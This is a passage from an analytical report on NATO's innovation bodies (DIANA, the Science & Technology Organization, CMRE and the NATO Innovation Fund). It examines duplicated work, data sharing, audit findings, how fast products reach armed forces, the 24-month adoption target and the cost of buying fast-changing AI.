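Comparing individual projects would show whether the bodies duplicate each other's work. For each undersea company that DIANA has funded, NATO's external auditors could check whether CMRE or an STO research group had already built or tested the same thing, and whether DIANA knew. Their performance audits examine the economy, efficiency and effectiveness of NATO's activities, while their financial audits check the accounts (NATO 2026). The clean opinions on the STO's and DIANA's 2024 accounts came from financial audits, which do not test for duplication. An audit of duplication would have to examine both bodies together.

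### Who could stop a duplicate project

If an audit found two bodies paying for the same work, it is unclear who below the Council would make one of them stop. The STB could do so if the project belonged to the STO, but it has no such power over DIANA.

Coordination is hard even inside the STO. Its research programme had 31 activities related to quantum technology in 2024, according to the NATO Science & Technology Organization, and CMRE had its own quantum projects. A list of proposed activities from NATO STO (2024) includes a research group to develop a taxonomy, or system of categories, for planning and coordinating the programme. If the STO needs a research group to sort its own activities, it would also find it difficult to keep track of other bodies' work.

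The NATO Innovation Board, an internal body, covers more of the system. NATO describes it as driving coherence among the innovation activities of its various bodies. Mircea Geoană chaired it in 2020 as Deputy Secretary General, a rank high enough to convene the heads of different bodies. However, NATO does not describe the Board as having a budget or a veto, and the Board cannot direct the Fund's private managers.

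The Deputy Permanent Representatives Committee, made up of the Allies' deputy ambassadors, has more political weight. The STO's 2021 review (NATO STO) covers both advice to the Committee and tasks the Committee had set. *Dynamic Messenger 2022* (Le Page, 2023) lists the Committee's strategy on emerging technologies, along with several ACT documents, among those that guide CMRE's programme. The Committee can therefore influence what the laboratory studies, but deputy ambassadors would probably not take on a job as detailed as choosing between two sonar projects.

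NATO's documents are inconsistent about the Committee's role. The 2025 Strategy makes it responsible for overall innovation policy, but NATO's November 2026 overview of innovation lists only the Council, the armaments directors and the Digital Policy Committee as supporting this work. This may be only an editorial omission, but it could leave outsiders unsure who is in charge.

Funding probably gives more control than any of these coordinating roles. ACT can stop a CMRE project by withdrawing its funding. Allied governments have representatives on both the STB and DIANA's board, so a government that noticed duplication could object in both. This works only if its representatives talk to each other, and they may come from different parts of the same ministry.

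The critics' case would be much weaker if NATO could name a project that one of these committees ended or redirected because another body was already doing the work. If the committees have known about such overlaps and let them continue, the critics are right that no one is in charge.

### Whether results pass between the bodies

Separate bodies can avoid repeating work if each can find out what the others have learned. *Parallel Progress, Divergent Systems*, an essay by Laryssa McGlashon for the NATO Association of Canada, quotes the STO's review of 2025 as finding that data sharing within the STO's own research programme is "largely limited to individual Research Task Groups", with "no standardized mechanism" for sharing between groups or countries.

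A research task group brings together national experts on one subject for up to three years. After the group disbands, another group may have trouble finding its data and collect similar data again. The STO is setting up a Data and Sharing Hub (DASH) to address this. McGlashon also blames differences in security classification and companies' rights over their data, which a new platform cannot remove by itself.

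The finding concerns groups inside the STO, so it is only indirect evidence about the STO's links with DIANA. It is still relevant because a start-up is unlikely to have better access to a group's data than colleagues elsewhere in the STO do.

CMRE has made more progress. It says its data catalogue now runs on both a NATO cloud and a public one, and that the first outside users have joined. The Wilton Park group also found that NATO's naval command, the STO and ACT were already working together in the maritime field, but it found no equivalent for the air and land commands. The alliance at least recognises the problem, since NATO's wider data strategy calls for a move from "isolated, private data repositories" to shared data spaces.

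Passing results to DIANA's companies is harder. Sprenger reports that the first 44 could ask NATO's scientists for advice, but that their work involved no classification requirements and they could leave at any time. Those terms attract companies that would otherwise avoid defence work, but they also give the STO's members a good reason to withhold sensitive measurements, such as those of a submarine's noise. In 2021, the Advisory Group suggested another link, in which the STO would check the science behind companies the Fund was considering.

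DIANA and the STO could show how well these links work by publishing how many companies have used STO data or advice, how often the Fund has asked the STO to assess a technology, and how many people use DASH to find other groups' data. It would be even more useful to know how often a company or research group changed its plans after learning that someone else in NATO had already done the work.

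## Do the newer bodies bring technology into service faster?

Allied governments set up DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund partly because they thought their armed forces were slow to use commercial technology. There is little evidence so far that either has made them faster. DIANA publishes the number of companies it selects, but much less information about what armed forces have bought as a result. The people involved also disagree about what causes the delay.

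### Three explanations for slow adoption

DIANA's leaders say that good technology already exists and that armed forces are slow to take it up. Ryan Benitez, its chief commercial officer, said that defence adoption "has, historically, taken years", according to Defence Online (2026). Thomas McSorley, its general counsel, says in Brainport Eindhoven's *DIANA aims to convert European innovations into military capability* that new products get stuck between a working proof of concept and a purchase. If they are right, NATO should focus on contracts, trials and procurement rules.

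The STO argues that fast adoption draws on earlier research and that governments have to keep funding that research. Mainsail supports this, because its few months of development followed years of research that ACT had paid for. An accelerator can shorten the last stage, but it will eventually have less research to draw on if the funding stops. The argument is strong for underwater sensing, where few companies have a reason to study how signals behave on the Arctic seabed, but weaker for general-purpose AI, where private companies pay for most of the research.

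A third view is that speed depends on national procurement, which no NATO body controls. NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) acknowledges that Allies develop military capabilities "almost entirely" at national level. Each government has its own budget cycle and tender rules, and DIANA cannot make a ministry buy the tested products it offers.

The way NATO plans adds to the delay. In 2026 a senior NATO official told reporters in Latvia that working with industry was easy compared with changing how NATO's staff plan, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace*. NATO's defence planning works on long cycles, while a drone can become obsolete within months.

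### How a company moves through DIANA

DIANA begins with a challenge, and its charter makes a challenge manager responsible for checking that several Allies, or NATO itself, are likely to adopt the results and that the products could also succeed commercially. The six challenges for the 2027 programme opened on 1 June 2026 and closed on 3 July (NATO DIANA, 2026).

DIANA's website describes three rounds of selection. Evaluators score a short technical proposal, then a longer one that also covers military relevance and commercial prospects, and finally question the remaining companies by video. Products must have reached at least level 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which roughly means the technology works in a laboratory. Universities and non-profit groups cannot apply, although the STO relies on universities for some of its research.

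The winners sign a contract worth 100,000 euros and start a six-month programme in January. They can try their products at DIANA's test centres, and DIANA may pay for some of the tests. DIANA then picks a few companies for a second phase, now called Mission Track, which lasts five to seven months and provides up to 300,000 euros more for demonstrating the product and finding a military buyer.

The Rapid Adoption Service is meant to help new products reach the point of purchase. A government that wants a product sets up an "opt-in programme" with DIANA and agrees a specification. DIANA can then award a research or prototype contract on the government's behalf, and other Allies can join later. If the prototype works, the government can buy the finished product without holding another competition. That could save a lot of time, but the government still has to find the money and decide to buy.

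On the 2027 timetable, a company would finish the first phase around the end of June 2027. If the second phase began immediately, it would end about 18 to 20 months after the challenge opened. A contract through the Rapid Adoption Service could come sooner, because companies do not have to complete the second phase to be eligible.

DIANA also has a quicker route, which it used for its 2026 challenge on military decision-making. Applications closed on 5 May, NATO DIANA (2026) announced the ten winners on 9 July, and their demonstrations were due by December. NATO DIANA's *FAQ* requires at least readiness level 7, a prototype that works in realistic conditions, so much of the extra speed comes from choosing products that are nearly finished. The route has no second phase, and NATO and the Allies decide whether to award any further contract.

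### The pace of research and investment

An STO research group usually starts with an exploratory team, which has about a year to work out whether the subject deserves a full group. If it does, a research task group works on it for up to three years. The process can take four years from first discussion to final report.

A research group may start with an open question, whereas DIANA starts with technology that already works in a laboratory and does not count the years spent getting it there. A group also usually produces a report, a dataset or material for a standard, and only occasionally a prototype such as ANTICIPE. It would therefore be misleading to conclude that DIANA is several times faster.

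The NATO Innovation Fund's 15-year investment period is longer still. The Fund can back a company whose product is years from sale. The investment may pay off even if all the customers are civilian, so a good financial return would not show that armed forces had received technology sooner. The Fund does take military use seriously enough to have a chief adoption officer. John Ridge held that post when DSEI Gateway, a defence trade fair's news service, quoted him before the 2025 summit.

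### Companies selected and products in service

DIANA announced its first intake of 44 companies in November 2023, and ten of them advanced to the second phase in September 2024, according to *NATO shepherds 10 firms whose tech could help the alliance* (Albon, 2024). DIANA chose 73 companies for its 2025 programme, and *NATO's DIANA moves to Phase 2 with focus on rapid adoption* (Cowan) reports that 14 advanced.

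The 2026 programme was much larger. In December 2025, DIANA announced that it had received over 3,600 proposals and selected 150 companies from 24 countries (NATO DIANA, 2025). The following May, it named the first five companies for Mission Track and planned to add up to ten more in August (NATO DIANA, 2026).

| Programme year | Companies selected | Companies in second phase | Share advancing |
|---|---|---|---|
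| 2024 | 44 | 10 | 23% |
| 2025 | 73 | 14 | 19% |
| 2026 | 150 | Up to 15 | At most 10% |

DIANA's yearly intake has more than tripled, while its second phase, which prepares companies for military buyers, has grown very little. DIANA may expect the Rapid Adoption Service to do some of the same work. It may also lack the money to support more companies at that stage.

Much less information exists on what happens afterwards. NATO DIANA (2026) reported in January that more than 25 companies had seen their technology "adopted by nations or tested in operational environments". That is a little over a fifth of the 117 companies selected for the two earlier programmes. But the figure combines adoption, which means regular use, with tests, which may last a few days and lead to nothing.

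Two contracts show what the Rapid Adoption Service has done so far. In December 2025 NATO DIANA (2025) described one awarded on behalf of the United Kingdom to MyLanguage, a Californian company whose software translates speech in 23 languages without an internet connection. British military medical staff were starting to try the software. MyLanguage had answered a call that DIANA issued in 2024, so the trial began at most two years after the call.

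On 17 April 2026, after the British contract, DIANA announced its first research and development contract on behalf of an Ally. The customer was Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence ministry's research agency. HonuWorx, a Scottish company, will study how to make its uncrewed undersea system work at greater depths and will build simulations of possible missions. NATO DIANA (2026) calls this an initial step towards a deployable system.

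Britain bought a trial and Canada bought an engineering study, so neither contract put a product into regular service. The Canadian case also fits the STO's argument, since the customer was a research agency that wanted more research. McSorley said in 2025 that five opt-in programmes were in place, so other contracts may be further along.

Some companies join DIANA for the contacts more than the money. An executive at Fossa, which makes connectivity technology, told Science|Business that the funding mattered little at his company's stage. He wanted access to military users and NATO's backing, and hoped that contacts with defence ministries would lead to long-term contracts. DIANA could help such a company even if it never won a DIANA-run contract, which makes DIANA's effect harder to measure.

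The best-documented product in regular use, the Mainsail prototype, comes from the older bodies. One success does not prove that CMRE is generally faster. Mainsail also had a big advantage because a NATO command wanted the software and helped pay for it, whereas DIANA's companies usually have to find such a customer.

### The auditors' findings on DIANA

The audit report on DIANA's 2024 accounts, which NATO released in November 2025, shows some difficulties of setting up a new body quickly. DIANA's spending more than doubled that year and its staff grew to 65. The auditors gave the corrected accounts a clean opinion and found no evidence that anyone had misused the money, but identified three weaknesses.

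The original version of DIANA's accounts included about 10 million euros in loan proceeds that it had not received in 2024. DIANA corrected the error, but auditors had found serious misstatements in its accounts every year since 2022.

DIANA's weak control over payments to companies mattered more for its main work. In 2024 it awarded 7.4 million euros in first-phase grants, 3 million in second-phase funding and about 1 million for tests. It paid the first- and second-phase money in advance without asking companies to account for their spending, and the agreements gave it no right to audit them. For the test funding, companies sent DIANA their own invoices instead of proof that they had paid a test centre. The auditors warned that this increased the risk of misuse and fraud.

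DIANA agreed to require financial reports. It said that first-phase money mainly covers the cost of taking part in the programme, that it already tracks participation, and that it pays second-phase money in instalments linked to progress.

The auditors' other concern was recruitment. They reviewed 39 hiring decisions and found that four temporary staff had voted on eight selection panels that led to 14 appointments. DIANA's rules allow only its regular international civilian staff to vote. DIANA replied that its managing director had been the only such employee when it became a NATO body in July 2023, so temporary staff had to help hire everyone else. It said the practice had ended by 2025. The auditors kept the finding because the board had approved the rule and DIANA had not followed it.

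None of this measures how quickly products reach armed forces, but it shows that DIANA gained some of its speed by doing without normal controls. Paying small companies promptly is useful, and requiring a short spending report afterwards should not slow them down much.

### The 24-month target and the innovation ranges

The 24-month target in the Rapid Adoption Action Plan covers everything from identifying a need to buying a new product and integrating it into the forces. Allies aim to spend about three months on market research and to complete testing and integration within 12 months of finding a possible solution. That leaves roughly nine months for contracts and the remaining steps. The timetable may vary with the product and its maturity.

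A NATO official called the target achievable in UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable*. It is too early to check this. Leaders endorsed the plan on 25 June 2025, and even for a need identified that day, the 24 months would not end until June 2027.

The plan relies on governments to change their procedures. They promised to accept more procurement risk and to describe problems to industry instead of writing detailed requirements from the start. A voluntary partnership should let them buy products that another Ally's innovation agency has already chosen through a competition. Procurement officials have begun to compare methods at a forum that first met in The Hague in June 2026, according to NCIA's *Allied procurement leaders convene at the inaugural NATO Allied Innovation Procurement Forum* (2026).

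The plan's most concrete addition is innovation ranges, permanent sites where companies can repeatedly test products in realistic conditions. Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden announced the first six in June 2025, according to NATO. The Finnish range held the first event that December. Seventeen companies, four of them Ukrainian, tested drones and counter-drone systems at the Latvian range in March 2026. The Latvian range planned five test campaigns for that year.

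NATO intends to give an "innovation badge" to products that pass agreed tests, and planned to award the first in September 2026. Observers from other test ranges are supposed to attend the tests so that results are comparable. The badge could save time if one Ally accepts another's results instead of repeating the tests. But each badge applies to one configuration of a product, and the company must retest the product after a significant change. In 2026, Allies were still discussing how large an update could be before it required a new test.

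The plan creates a new use for DIANA's test centres, where products may also earn badges. ACT has to work with a process that starts from problems and experiments, which suits its exercises better than its traditional job of setting requirements. Allies agreed to consider strengthening financing tools such as the NIF, but did not promise the Fund any money. The plan does not give the STO a specific task, although the ranges need the kind of test methods that STO researchers develop.

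### The Ankara measures

Allied leaders added an Innovation Scale-Up Package at their July 2026 summit in Ankara. It addresses a later stage, when a company has a good product and a willing customer but cannot make enough of the product. The package covers demand, finance and manufacturing, and NATO has published it in full.

NATO published its first public list of priorities for innovators. The five areas are large land formations, air and missile defence, deep strike, medical treatment and evacuation, and logistics. Governments also agreed to link new challenges and experiments to a contracting route chosen in advance. This could help DIANA's companies more than another grant, because they would know who might buy a successful product and how.

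The Allies called on banks, pension funds and other investors to put a much larger share of their capital into defence technology over the next three years. The NIF is supposed to help attract that capital. The package gives the Fund no new money, though Canada brought some when it joined later.

The manufacturing measure is the NATO Engine, a network that matches companies with factories that have spare capacity. The NATO Support and Procurement Agency runs it as a pilot, and companies make their own commercial agreements with the factories. A separate pilot catalogue lists new products that Allies can consider when they buy equipment.

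ACT is to help suppliers through its existing innovation work, and the priority list will also guide the other NATO bodies. The STO again has no named role or new funding. That is understandable in a package about production, but it does not address the STO's case for more investment in research.

### What AI's pace means for buyers and researchers

Delay is especially costly when armed forces buy AI, because a newer model may soon do the same work for much less. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark, or standard test, falls 13-fold a year. The cost after *t* years would then be the original cost divided by 13 to the power *t*:

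- After 24 months, 13 × 13 = 169, so the cost would be 169 times lower.
- After three years, 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197, so the cost would be about 2,200 times lower.

AI work that costs 100,000 euros today would cost about 2,100 euros after 18 months, when a company might be finishing DIANA's second phase, about 590 euros after two years and less than 50 euros after three. These figures depend on the assumed rate and cover only the AI. The cost of vehicles, secure networks and staff training will not fall nearly as fast. Benchmark scores also do not measure how well a system works in combat.

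At that rate, a government that chooses a model at the start of a 24-month purchase could find by the end that a newer one matches it at less than 1% of the running cost. It would do better to specify the task and the required performance, and let the supplier replace the model. Leasing could also help. One speaker, as reported by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, described service contracts that keep a system up to date. Each new model would still need testing, so badges tied to one configuration could cause delays.

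A three-year research group has a similar problem. If it chooses a model in its first month and reports at the end, few readers will still want that model. It may also reject an approach as too expensive that could become cheap before the report appears. Groups that study particular models should publish early and repeat their tests as new models come out.

Some of the STO's work should last longer. A good test method defines realistic conditions and what counts as a mistake, so researchers can use it on each new model. Standards for exchanging data let armed forces replace one part of a system without rebuilding the rest. Human factors research also stays useful for longer, because people's attention and their tendency to trust a machine change much less than software does. Researchers would still need to recheck ANTICIPE's results with a new model, since operators should trust a tool only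 as far as its error rate justifies.

### The data that would settle the dispute

To show whether the newer bodies are faster, NATO would need to publish dates for each project: when an Ally identified the need, when work began, when the first contract and first purchase were made, and when ordinary units started using the product. It would also need to do this for projects from CMRE, ACT and the STO's research groups, and record how mature each technology was at the start. DIANA already has some of this information, because companies report on their technical progress after the first phase and its board receives monthly performance reports.

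The dates alone would not show whether DIANA had an effect, since it selects promising companies that might have found military customers anyway. DIANA scores its applicants, so it could compare those that narrowly won a place with those that narrowly missed out. If the winners sold products to armed forces sooner or more often, that would be good evidence that the programme works.

National figures would test the third explanation. If the same product took one Ally ten months to buy and another four years, the delay would probably lie in procurement. If most products failed their tests, the STO would have a stronger case for more research. NATO should also count how many products are still in use a year after delivery, because a fast purchase has little value if the equipment ends up in storage.
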